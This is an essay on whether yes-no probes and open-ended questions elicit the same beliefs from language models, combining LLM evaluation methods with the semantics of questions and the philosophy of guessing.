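# Do Yes-No Probes and Open-Ended Questions Elicit the Same Beliefs from Language Models?

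## Two ways of asking a model what it believes

Researchers mostly find out what a language model believes by asking it questions and reading its replies. They can ask a yes-no question, which names a possible answer, or an open-ended question, which doesn't. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example of "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of France?" A current model will normally answer both correctly for a fact this famous, but it may get only one right when the fact is more obscure.

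Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model, about an obscure set of facts, the final scores of American professional basketball games from around 2013. When asked for the score, the model got it right about half the time. When shown a score, it accepted the correct one in 80 percent of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would do fairly well on the last two tasks and very badly on the first. There is no single answer to how well GPT 5.4 knows these results until someone chooses the form of the test, and a tester who reports one number has already made that choice, perhaps without noticing.

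Tests of honesty depend on the form of the question even more. Lying is usually defined as stating something one believes to be false, so a test for it needs both a model's belief and a statement that conflicts with that belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built 1,500 such test cases in *The MASK Benchmark*. They put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, then ask it about the same fact in a neutral way and compare the answers. But a model might give one answer to the neutral open-ended question and say yes when asked whether a different answer is true. If it then repeats the first answer under pressure, it counts as honest when its belief is taken from the open-ended question and as lying when its belief is taken from the yes-no question. Its behaviour under pressure can't show which verdict is right.

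### Reading an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. An experimenter has to choose how to turn these probabilities into an answer, and there are three common ways to do it.

Greedy decoding adds the most likely next token to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. People loosely call the result the model's most likely reply, but picking the most likely token at each step may not produce the most likely reply overall. Greedy decoding gives a single answer and doesn't show how close the next most likely answer was.

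One can instead draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, generate a hundred replies this way, and count the answers. If seventy replies name Paris, Paris has a frequency of 0.7. The frequency also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. When the answer is a single token, the experimenter can often skip the counting because the token's probability approximates the frequency that repeated identical queries would give, as *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) points out.

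The remaining way is to write down a string oneself and compute how probable the model makes it. The model generates nothing here. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation. For a question *x* and a string *y* of *m* tokens,

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

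Each token multiplies a string's probability by a number below one, so long strings tend to score lower than short ones, whether or not they are true. To compensate, some experimenters divide the log probability by the string's length. Others subtract the log probability that the string has without the question, because some strings are more common than others. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which are equally correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, though nobody should expect a model to produce them equally often.

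These readings can give different answers to the same question. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which an experimenter who looks only at the first token will record as option A. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, first-token probabilities badly misrepresent the text that follows. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared free generation, string scoring, label scoring and rating scales on the same items about irony, metaphor and similar topics, and no method was best for all four models. Those models are now old, and the choice of method seemed to matter most for the weakest of them, so the size of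 the effect may not carry over to current systems.

Researchers still use both methods, partly because they cannot always choose between them. Many companies hide their models' probabilities from outsiders, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of university-level mathematics questions, scores models with public weights by the probabilities they assign to fixed strings and scores closed models by the text they generate. Some of the gap in scores between the two groups could come from this difference in method.

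A low temperature does not guarantee a steady answer either. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) tested 396 combinations of model, language and yes-no question three times each at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its likeliest token. All three runs gave the same yes or no in 331 of them. Stability ranged from 98.0 percent for a GPT model in English to 71.7 percent for another model in Chinese. Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" in the instruction left 328 of the 331 stable answers unchanged. When a single yes-no reply conflicts with a single open reply, the reason may therefore be only that the model's answers vary between runs.

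### Yes-no probes, open questions and multiple choice

A *yes-no probe* names one possible answer, the *candidate*, and asks the model whether it is right. In the example, the candidate is Paris. The model has only two possible replies, "yes" and "no". An *open question* names no candidate. It asks who, what, where or when, or asks for free text, so it has many possible replies, such as different names, places or numbers.

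Multiple choice shares features with both formats. Like a yes-no probe, it shows the model candidate answers, so the model doesn't have to produce its own. But the candidates compete for a single slot, as they do in an open-ended prompt like "The capital of France is ...". A model can answer "yes" to Paris in one yes-no probe and "yes" to Lyon in the next. A multiple-choice question that permits only one answer hides this inconsistency because the model can't choose both.

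Showing a model the candidate answers changes its task. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe multiple choice as telling a right answer apart from wrong ones, which does not require producing the right one. In one of their examples, the model DeepSeek v3 picks the correct option from the list but gives a wrong answer when it sees only the question. They also trained a small model on lists of options with the questions removed. It chose correctly 83 percent of the time on the second version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with two options per question. Its choices could hardly reflect beliefs about questions it never saw. Chandak and colleagues note that this result shows the lists contain clues, but that a model that also sees the question may not use them.

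A yes-no probe gives the model no other options to compare, though an absurd candidate is still easy to reject. Davidson and colleagues observe that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France much more easily than "London". A model's success in rejecting wrong candidates therefore depends on which ones the person writing the probe chose.

How a question is asked and how the answer is read are separate choices, but researchers often change both at once in published results. Biderman and colleagues ran ARC, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, in two standard ways. In the first, the model was given only the question, and they scored each option as a fixed string. This amounts to an open question with a restricted reading of the answer. In the second, the model was given the question and all the options with letters, and they scored the letters. On the harder part of the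 benchmark, Mistral-7B rose from 50 percent with the first method to 72 percent with the second, while Falcon-7B fell from 40 to 26. Both are small models from 2023, but because their scores moved in opposite directions, no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), which puts yes-no questions about stories to models in several languages, uses the term *readout* for the combination of a question form, a constraint on the answer and a way of reading the answer. Comparisons of yes-no probes with open questions usually compare two readouts that differ in more than the question. Rodriguez and colleagues, for instance, compare the probability that a model says "yes" when shown a candidate answer (the *validator score*) with the probability that it produces that candidate in reply to the open question (the *generator score*). The validator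 score is the probability of one short word, whereas the generator score is the probability of a string that may be long, rare or one of several ways to say the same thing.

### A working sense of "belief"

By a model's belief, we mean here whatever consistently guides its answers on a topic. We leave open for now whether models have beliefs in the fuller sense that people do.

Ren and colleagues use a similar notion of belief. In their example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so when asked, and will also give directions to Paris when a traveller in the south of France asks the way to the capital. They define a belief as the model's answer to a factual question when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. To measure this, they ask a neutral question three times, and if the fact has only two possible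 values, they also ask two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, are more tolerant of conflicting replies. They suppose that each of a model's replies reflects, with some noise, a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. To test this, they took 500 cases in each of three domains and gave models 16 differently worded requests about each case. The cases in one domain were patients who might have kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred the hidden number from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were good for the most capable models and much worse for weaker ones.

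The two approaches disagree about a model that confirms Paris as the capital of France in a yes-no probe but answers "Lyon" to the open question. Under the rule of Ren and colleagues, the model has no belief about the capital. Under the other approach, it may well have one, and one of the two replies reports it badly. The less strict approach seems better suited to comparing the methods, because it lets one ask which method reports the belief more faithfully, while the strict rule excludes such cases. But the good results of Smolin and Wilder do not automatically extend to open questions, because all 16 requests concerned the same two-valued unknown (whether the patient has the disease) and none asked the model to supply a name or a place.

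### Three senses of "the same belief"

Two methods can elicit the same belief in three increasingly strong senses. They may give the same verdict on a claim, so that the model accepts that Paris is the capital of France under both methods or rejects it under both. They may give the same ranking of candidate answers, from most to least likely. Or they may give the same probabilities.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know what a model believes about the capital of Australia. She gives it three separate yes-no probes and records the probability of "yes" for each. Then she asks "What is the capital of Australia?" a hundred times and counts how often the model gives each answer.

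| Candidate | Probability of "yes" | Share of open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Sydney | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Melbourne | 0.03 | 0.10 |

If she accepts whatever scores above one half, the verdicts and the rankings agree for all three cities. But the probabilities differ by 0.20 on average, which matters for a bet. Someone who stakes four dollars to win one on Canberra needs a probability above 0.8 to expect a profit, and the probability is that high in the middle column but not in the right-hand column. If the open answers had split 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 instead, the rankings would have differed too, but every verdict would have stayed the same.

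Smolin and Wilder found the same pattern in real data. For the weaker models, replies to differently framed decisions could sometimes track one hidden degree of belief while its numerical scale changed with the framing. A high correlation between scores can therefore hide changes in individual judgments, so *Same Judgment, Different Yes* also reports the average absolute difference between them.

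Yes-no probes and open questions cannot be expected to give exactly equal probabilities, since a model's stated probabilities vary even when the prompt is the same. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) repeatedly asked models for probabilities with the same prompt and found an average standard deviation of about 0.10. Merely telling the models that they would be scored by mean squared error moved the figures by about 0.12, and by 0.22 for a Llama model. Given this variation, a gap of 0.05 between a yes-no probe and an open question would mean little, but the 0.30 gap for Canberra would be harder to attribute to noise.

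Any real gap that remains can have several causes. The two questions may ask for logically different things, so that both replies are correct. A model may also apply different rules to the same credence, the probability it gives to a claim. It may say "yes" only when that probability is above one half, but answer the open question with its most probable candidate even at 0.3. A model may fail to recall an answer that it would confirm if shown it, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. It may have a response bias, a tendency to say "yes" or "no" whatever the candidate. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that turning neutral A-or-B questions in English into yes-no questions raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31 and 203 percent, depending on the model. Finally, a model has to choose what to include in a free-text answer, so it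 may leave out something that it would have confirmed.

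## What yes-no and who-or-what questions ask for

A yes-no question has two possible answers, while an open question such as "What is the capital of France?" has many, since any of thousands of cities could be named. This is true no matter who is answering. To work out how much an answer to one kind of question tells us about the answer to the other, we need an account of what a question is.

### Questions as sets of possible answers

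Most accounts of what questions mean go back to three principles that the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed in 1958. *Questions*, a survey by Groenendijk and Stokhof, builds its discussion on them. The first is that an answer is a statement, so "Paris" is short for "The capital of France is Paris". The second is that the possible answers to a question exclude one another and together cover every possibility. The third is that knowing what a question means is knowing what would count as an answer to it, which doesn't require knowing which answer is true.

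Groenendijk and Stokhof turn these principles into a picture. Take all the situations that might be the actual one, and put two of them in the same cell whenever the true and complete answer would be the same in both. For "Who did it?", the cell of a situation *w* is

cell(w) = {w′ : exactly the same people did it in w′ as in w}.

Every situation falls in exactly one cell, so the cells form a partition, and on this view the question is that partition. A statement answers the question completely if all the situations in which it is true lie inside one cell, and partially if it rules out at least one cell. A question Q settles a question R if every cell of Q lies inside some cell of R.

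An ordinary yes-no question has two cells. "Did Ann do it?" and "Did Ann not do it?" have the same cells, at least in logic, with the labels "yes" and "no" swapped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives a related pair, "Is the door open?" and "Is the door open or closed?", which have the same complete answers, although only the first can be answered "yes". In the study of acquiescence bias mentioned earlier, answers shifted towards "no" when A-or-B questions became yes-no questions. Where A and B were the only options, both wordings had the same cells, so a difference in what was asked can't explain the shift.

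Hamblin himself offered a looser theory in 1973. A question's meaning is still the set of its possible answers, but more than one of them can be true. For example, the set for "Who is coming to dinner?" contains both "Paul is coming" and "Nina is coming". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the theory doesn't explain what makes a reply belong in the set. "Only Paul and Nina are coming" is also a sensible reply, but Hamblin leaves it out.

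Groenendijk and Stokhof raise a different objection. Someone who knows who is coming to dinner seems thereby to know whether Bill is coming. This inference follows if questions are treated as partitions, but not if they are treated as sets of compatible answers with the standard definition of entailment. The objection matters here because we need the same inference to derive a yes-no answer from an open one.

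The partition theory has trouble with questions such as "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" The natural answers are "If Ann comes, Bill will" and "If Ann comes, Bill won't". If we read these as ordinary logical conditionals, both are true when Ann stays at home, so they don't divide the situations into separate cells.

Ciardelli, Groenendijk and Roelofsen, in *Inquisitive Semantics*, therefore identify a question with the set of all bodies of information that resolve it. They represent each body of information by the set of situations it leaves open. If a body of information resolves a question, so does any body of information that adds to it. The weakest ones that resolve the question are its *alternatives*. Alternatives may overlap, and a partition is the special case in which they don't overlap.

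The choice of theory makes no difference for many factual questions. Ciardelli and colleagues point out that if at most one thing can satisfy a question, its alternatives always partition some part of the possible situations. We can therefore treat "What is the capital of France?" as a set of cells, and use overlapping alternatives only when a question may have several right answers.

### Three suspects

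Suppose a necklace has gone missing and exactly one of Ann, Ben and Cal took it. There are then three possible situations. "Did Ann do it?" divides these into two cells, one in which Ann is guilty and one in which Ben or Cal is. "Who did it?" divides them into three, one for each suspect.

If we no longer assume a single culprit, each of the three suspects can be guilty or not, regardless of the others, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. "Did Ann do it?" still has two cells, now with four situations in each. "Who did it?" has eight cells, one for each situation: nobody, each suspect alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together.

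We can also measure how much there is to learn from each question. Learning something that had probability *p* gives log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit. The expected information from a question is the average over its possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. It is greatest when the answers are equally likely, which gives 1 bit for two answers and log₂ *n* bits for *n* answers.

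| Question | Who could have done it | Cells | Most bits at stake | Bits if all situations are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ann do it? | Exactly one suspect | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Who did it? | Exactly one suspect | 3 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Did Ann do it? | Any group, or nobody | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Who did it? | Any group, or nobody | 8 | 3 | 3 |

The 0.92 in the top row is the probability-weighted average of two unequal replies. A "yes" had a probability of one third and gives 1.58 bits, while a "no" had a probability of two thirds and gives 0.58. The imbalance grows with the number of candidates. With a hundred equally likely suspects and one culprit, the reply to "Who did it?" gives 6.64 bits on average, while the reply to "Did Ann do it?" gives about 0.08, because we are already almost certain it will be "no".

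So a model that correctly rejects a wrong candidate may know very little. In the basketball test, for instance, a model that remembered only which team won could reject every score that had the other team winning, without knowing the actual score.

### From one kind of question to the other

A full answer to "Who did it?", such as "Ann and Ben, and nobody else", settles every yes-no question about whether a particular suspect did it: yes for Ann, yes for Ben and no for Cal. Each of the eight cells of the who-question lies inside one of the two cells of "Did Cal do it?" But a bare "yes" to that question doesn't settle who did it, because the four situations in which Cal did it belong to four different cells of the who-question.

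We also can't count on the answer to one yes-no question to settle another. Groenendijk and Stokhof show that every possible answer to one settles the other only if the two questions are equivalent or one of them is trivial. If we ask whether Ann and Ben did it together, a "yes" tells us that Ann did it, but a "no" doesn't tell us whether she did.

Together, though, three yes-no answers, one for each suspect, pick out exactly one of the eight situations. This works only if the list of suspects is complete. If Dan the gardener also had a key, then "yes" for Ann and "no" for Ben and Cal leaves open whether Ann acted alone or with Dan. Groenendijk and Stokhof similarly point out that knowing who will be at a party isn't the same as knowing who will not be there, unless one also knows which people are in question.

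When exactly one person did it, a single "yes" is enough to identify them. If Ann did it, nobody else did, including people not on the list of suspects. A single "no" rules out only Ann. With three suspects, Ann, Ben and Cal, a second "no" identifies the culprit by elimination, but if Dan is also a suspect, it takes a third.

The same asymmetry affects what we can infer from a model's replies. Suppose a model is consistent, sure of its answers, and assumes that a country has one capital. If it answers "yes" when asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, we know what it should say when asked to name the capital, whereas a "no" to Sydney only rules out one answer.

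The number of yes-no questions we need to find the one culprit among *n* suspects depends on whether each question may name only one person. If so, we need up to *n* − 1 questions, since clearing everyone else identifies the last suspect as the culprit. Asking about groups is much faster. "Is the culprit one of these fifty?" halves a list of a hundred, and repeated halving finds the culprit in log₂ *n* questions, rounded up. No method can guarantee fewer, because no yes-no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining suspects.

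For a hundred suspects, that means 7 questions about groups, compared with up to 99 about individuals (around 50 on average, if all are equally likely). For three suspects, both methods can take two questions, so our example doesn't show the difference. If any group might have done it, asking about groups isn't guaranteed to save any questions. There are then 2ⁿ situations for *n* suspects, and log₂ of 2ⁿ is *n*, so we can't guarantee an answer with fewer than one question per suspect.

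Yes-no probes are the slower method. Questions about groups can also be misunderstood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" One can take this as a yes-no question or as a request to pick one of the three countries. Someone who means it as a request to pick assumes that Jones lives in one of them. Similarly, someone who writes a multiple-choice question without a "none of the above" option assumes that one of the listed answers is correct.

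### Where the reduction breaks down

So far we have had a short, complete list of suspects, but real questions often come without one. A yes-no question, or one that spells out its options, has a finite number of direct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a who-or-what question may have indefinitely or even infinitely many, and gives the example "What is the smallest prime number greater than 12?" No finite series of yes-no questions about single numbers covers all the candidates. Someone who starts with 13 will succeed at once, but only because they already had a good idea where to look.

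A list of possible answers can also be finite without anyone having it. Nobody has a list of everyone who might have written an anonymous eighteenth-century pamphlet. A tester has to choose some names, and the model's verdicts on those names don't answer "Who wrote it?" A model that knows the author could correctly reject every name on the tester's list if the author isn't on it.

Some questions may have no list of possible answers. Groenendijk and Stokhof's example is "What are questions?", which their own survey addresses. People make up answers to it as they go along, and tend to judge them as more or less helpful rather than as true or false. (Groenendijk and Stokhof call only questions of this sort "open", a much narrower use of the word than the one here.) They leave undecided whether such questions really are a different kind. If they are, the reduction doesn't apply to them, because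 we could ask "Is this a good account of questions?" about any number of accounts without exhausting the possible answers.

#### One example or all of them

A tourist who asks "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" needs only one place, so either the railway station or a nearby bookshop will do. Someone planning to distribute foreign newspapers might ask the same question and want to know every shop in town that sells one. Linguists call these the *mention-some* and *mention-all* readings.

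Groenendijk and Stokhof argue that the tourist is asking a separate question, not a mention-all question to which part of the answer will do. "Not at the Bijenkorf", which rules out one shop, is a good partial answer to the mention-all question, but it doesn't help the tourist, who needs to hear of a place that does sell the paper. This seems to me a good argument, and it suggests that the two readings differ in meaning and not just in how much of the answer the person asking will accept.

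A detective has three suspects, any number of whom may have taken part, and needs just one culprit to question. The detective is asking for an example, so the alternatives are "Ann did it", "Ben did it" and "Cal did it". Each is true in four of the eight possible situations, and they overlap wherever two suspects acted together. If all eight situations are equally likely, "Ann did it" gives 1 bit of information, compared with 3 bits for a full answer, and gives no information about whether Ben or Cal took part.

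Even when a reply is a list, we may not know whether it is meant to be complete, though someone who asks which students passed and hears "Alfred and Bill" will normally conclude that nobody else did. A *weakly exhaustive* answer names everyone who passed, and a *strongly exhaustive* answer adds that there were no others. We can infer a "no" for the remaining students only if the answer is strongly exhaustive.

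Groenendijk and Stokhof illustrate the difference with an example in which only Mary and Suzy are coming to dinner, but John believes that Mary, Suzy and Bill are coming. Groenendijk and Stokhof say it would be wrong to credit John with knowing who is coming, even though he is right about Mary and Suzy. A tester who asked him yes-no questions only about those two would not discover his mistake.

Capitals can raise the same difficulty. South Africa divides its government between Pretoria, Cape Town and Bloemfontein. A model might answer "Pretoria" when asked for the capital and then say "yes" when asked whether Cape Town is a capital of South Africa. The replies conflict only if "Pretoria" was meant as a complete list. A tester can avoid much of this trouble by explicitly asking for either one answer or all of them.

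#### Levels of detail and different names

Two answers can also both be right when one is a more precise version of the other. In an example from Ciardelli and colleagues, "at home" may be enough to answer "Where is Mary?" in one conversation, while "in the bathroom" is needed in another. Similarly, "Paris" and "France" are both correct answers to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", and a model should say "yes" to both. A tester who treats them as competing answers will wrongly count the two yeses as a contradiction.

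Asking for the city divides the situations into smaller cells than asking for the country does. If we know which country each city is in, we can infer the country from the city, but not the reverse. The reduction therefore works only if the open question and the yes-no questions use the same level of detail, or if someone has worked out how the levels relate.

Names cause a related problem. Suppose a detective knows that the butler took the necklace, but doesn't know that Ben is the butler. She can answer "Who did it?" with "the butler" but can't answer "Did Ben do it?", and this isn't inconsistent. Groenendijk and Stokhof show that a full answer to the who-question settles the yes-no question about a named person only if we also know who that person is. They distinguish a *nominal* answer, which gives a name or description, from a *real* answer, which identifies the person for the one who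 asked.

What counts as identifying something depends on the asker's purpose. In an example from Ciardelli and colleagues, two cards lie face down and someone asks, "What is the winning card?" A player who wants to pick it up needs to hear "the one on the left", while someone learning the rules needs to hear "the six of hearts". Both replies could be true, but each could be a complete answer for one person and useless to the other.

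A language model might give "Mark Twain" as the author of *Huckleberry Finn* but answer "no" when asked whether Samuel Clemens (Twain's real name) wrote it. The model may lack only the link between the names, not the fact about the book. A yes-no question about whether Twain and Clemens were the same man would help show which it lacks.

#### When no answer is right

Someone who asks an open question usually assumes that it has an answer. In a standard definition by Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a question *presupposes* a statement if the statement must be true for the question to have a true answer. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that there was exactly one President that year. An answer that denies a presupposition is called *corrective*, and most theorists don't count it as a direct answer.

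Theorists differ over how much a who-question presupposes. In the logical system that Groenendijk and Stokhof present, "nobody" is an ordinary answer to a who-question, which is why our example had eight cells. If we presuppose that somebody took the necklace, we remove the "nobody" cell and seven remain.

Suppose the necklace slipped behind a drawer. Then the true answer to "Did Ann take it?" is "no", and the same is true for Ben and Cal. "Who took it?" has no true answer that names a person, so the right reply is that nobody did. If the tester accepts only a name, an answerer who got all three yes-no questions right has to say something false or refuse to answer.

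Yes-no questions can have presuppositions too. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place, and if it didn't, neither "yes" nor "no" is quite right. But changing "Did Ann take it?" to "Who took it?" typically adds the presupposition that someone took it. Someone who answers "no" when asked about each of three people may be denying that anyone did.

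## Disagreements a consistent answerer would also show

A detective is sure that exactly one of Ann, Ben and Cal took the necklace. Her credence is 0.45 for Ann, 0.35 for Ben and 0.20 for Cal. If her sergeant asks "Who did it?", her best answer is Ann. If he asks "Did Ann do it?", her best answer is "no", because there is a 0.55 chance that one of the others did. "No" is also her best answer for Ben and for Cal. So she names Ann when asked who did it, but answers "no" when asked about each suspect separately, even though her credences have not changed.

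The detective is a *coherent answerer*, meaning that all her replies come from one set of credences that obeys the laws of probability. Her replies clash because she answers the open question by comparing the suspects individually and picking the most likely one, but answers a yes-no probe by comparing one suspect with all the others combined.

This clash can arise only when no suspect's probability exceeds the detective's threshold for saying "yes". Suppose that threshold is one half. If she gave Ann a probability of 0.6, the others would share the remaining 0.4, so she would both name Ann and confirm her. With only two suspects, the methods could disagree only if the suspects were exactly tied. With a hundred suspects, the most likely one may have a probability barely above 1 percent. We should therefore expect the clash mostly when a question has many possible answers and the answerer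 knows little.

This kind of disagreement is more common when the threshold for answering yes is higher. Rodriguez and colleagues, for instance, ask models whether a piece of writing follows every instruction in a prompt, and tell them to output "NO" if they are uncertain. A coherent model that obeyed this could answer "NO" even if it thought the writing was 70 percent likely to follow every instruction.

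The threshold can explain why an answerer names an answer it would not confirm, but not why it confirms one it would not name. If the detective names her most likely suspect and says "yes" only when she puts the probability of guilt above one half, she will name anyone she would confirm. In the basketball test, GPT 5.4 accepted the correct score much more often than it produced it, which an answerer following both of the detective's rules could not do.

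An answerer who draws her open answers at random, in proportion to her credences, could confirm an answer in a yes-no probe but give a different one to the open question. If she gave every correct score a credence of 0.6, she would confirm all of them but produce only 60 percent. Her other open answers would be scores she would reject in a yes-no probe. A tester who compares one sampled reply with a yes-no verdict will therefore find some disagreement, even when the answerer's credence in a candidate is well above the threshold for saying yes.

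### Thinking as guessing

Philosophers have found the same split in what people can reasonably say they think. Mandelkern (2026), in *Mind & Language*, describes two fair lotteries with 1,000 tickets each. Susie holds 450 in each, and the lotteries differ only in who owns the other 550.

| Who holds the other 550 tickets | Do you think Susie will win? | Who do you think will win? |
|---|---|---|
| Billie | No | Billie |
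| 550 people with one ticket each | No | Susie |

Mandelkern finds these replies natural, and they challenge the theory that believing something means having a high enough credence in it. Susie's chance of winning is 0.45 throughout. If the threshold for belief is higher than that, nobody is entitled to think that she will win the second lottery. If it is lower, someone is entitled to think both that she will win and that she will lose, since losing has a probability of 0.55.

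Isaac Levi had already made belief depend on a set of alternatives in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, reduce his measure of how good an answer is to

value = P(answer) − q × (number of alternatives the answer leaves open) / n,

where *n* is the number of alternatives and *q*, between 0 and 1, is the answerer's boldness. It pays to leave an alternative open only if its probability is above *q*/*n*. We can check this against the second lottery with a boldness of 0.95. For the who-question there are 551 alternatives, so the bar is about 0.0017. Susie clears it and the people with one ticket don't, which leaves "Susie" as the answer. For the yes-no question there are two alternatives, and the bar rises to 0.475. Susie's 0.45 now falls short, so the answer is "no". The same boldness also gives both of the natural replies about the first lottery.

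Levi's rule gives a different result for the detective. Even the boldest answerer would reply "Ann or Ben", because with three suspects the bar for keeping a suspect in the answer can't rise above one third, and Ben is at 0.35. Dorst and Mandelkern also object that the formula can rank a self-contradictory answer above "yes". When the question is whether something with a probability of 0.38 will happen, and boldness is above 0.76, "yes" has a negative value and a self-contradictory answer has a value of 0.

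Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, proposes that to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. He treats questions as partitions, as in the previous section. For example, horses A, B and C have a 40, 35 and 25 percent chance of winning a race. It is reasonable to think that A will win if the question is {A wins, B wins, C wins}, but not if it is {A wins, A doesn't win}, where it is reasonable to think that A won't. Thinking therefore relates a person, a claim and a question, though we normally leave the question unsaid.

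Such a guess can be reasonable however low the credence. If one person holds ten of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 990 others hold one each, "I think she'll win" is a reasonable reply to "Who do you think will win?", although her chance is 1 percent. A guess can also become unreasonable even as its credence rises. If a better-informed tipster gives A a 45 percent chance, B 50 percent and the third horse 5 percent, A is likelier to win than before, but the reasonable guess is now B.

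Holguín also applies this to levels of detail. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that James Bond is in London, and a 20 percent chance each that he is in Berlin, Frankfurt or Munich. The best guess about his city is London, and the best guess about his country is Germany. So a tester can get replies that look contradictory from two open questions, without a yes-no probe. *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (2025) develops a formal model of this sort of belief and examines whether beliefs persist when the question becomes more or less detailed.

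Holguín doesn't require anyone to guess, so "I don't know" is a reasonable reply in all these cases. A partial guess is reasonable too. The detective may say "Ann or Ben" but not "Ann or Cal", because the second skips Ben, who is likelier than Cal. Holguín also argues that thinking something and believing it are probably the same, since it sounds odd to claim one without the other. If he is right, the detective believes relative to one question that Ann did it and relative to the other that Ann didn't, and neither reply misreports her beliefs.

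### Accuracy against informativeness

Dorst and Mandelkern explain why people guess like this. Their example is Latif, who got into four law schools. Based on past applicants, he has a 38 percent chance of going to Yale, 30 percent Harvard, 20 percent Stanford and 12 percent New York University. "Yale" is a natural guess about where he will go, but "not Yale" is a strange one, even though it is much more likely to be true.

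On their account, a guesser wants to be right but also wants to narrow things down. A false guess is worth nothing, and a true one is worth more the more it rules out. The expected value of a guess is

value = P(guess) × J^(share of the possible answers that it rules out),

where *J*, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser cares about being informative.

| Guess about where Latif will go | Probability | Share ruled out | Value if J = 5 | Value if J = 12 |
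|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 3/4 | 1.27 | 2.45 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 1/2 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 1/4 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Not Yale | 0.62 | 1/4 | 0.93 | 1.15 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A guesser with a *J* of 5 should answer "Yale or Harvard", and one with a *J* of 12 should answer "Yale". Neither should answer "not Yale", because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" rules out just as much and is more likely to be true.

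If someone asks "Will Latif go to Yale?" instead, there are only two possible answers, and each rules out half of them. The two answers are therefore equally informative, and "no" is more probable, so it is the better answer whatever *J* is. The guesser with a *J* of 12 should answer "Yale" to the open question and "no" to the yes-no probe, even though her credences and how much she cares about informativeness are the same in both cases.

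People's guesses roughly follow this pattern. *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes an experiment by Quillien's group in which people saw a box of twelve coloured balls and guessed the colour of one drawn at random. They could name as many of the four colours as they liked. When there were three balls of each colour, almost everyone named all four. When there were nine of one colour and one of each of the others, most people named only one. When the counts were six, three, two and one, about half named one colour and half named two.

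The theory of Dorst and Mandelkern fits these results fairly well but fails for a box with four colours in counts of five, three, three and one. It predicts that most people will name two colours, but they mostly named one or three. Quillien and his colleagues think that a guess conveys a rough picture of the probabilities, so naming only one of two equally common colours would wrongly suggest that it was more common than the other.

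Many tests of language models don't allow this freedom. If a tester insists on a single name, an answerer with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 will say "Ann", and so will one with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Only the first will then answer "no" about Ann, because it gives her a probability below 0.5, and requiring a single name helped produce the disagreement between its two answers.

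### Are such guesses incoherent?

Teague, in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry*, accepts that the guesses about Latif sound right but doubts that they can all be rational. Someone who guesses "Yale" when asked where Latif will go seems to commit herself to a view on whether he will go to Yale, so she contradicts herself if she then guesses that he won't. Teague argues that calling these different questions doesn't help much, because they share a possible answer.

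Teague's main argument is about how people investigate hard questions. A detective who can't work out who the murderer is may ask whether it was the butler. Asking the smaller question makes sense only if her answer to it constrains her answer to the larger one. Teague also points out that it sounds bad to guess that Latif won't go to Yale while still wondering whether he will go to Harvard, Stanford, NYU or Yale.

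Holguín replies to an objection of this kind by comparing "think" with other words whose meaning shifts with context. "Ann can speak Finnish, but she can only speak English" sounds contradictory, but both halves may be true because she is able to learn Finnish but now speaks only English. People don't notice the shift in "can" and may not notice it in "think" either. He adds that every theory has to explain why "I think Bond is in London" and "I think Bond is in Germany" are both acceptable on the same evidence.

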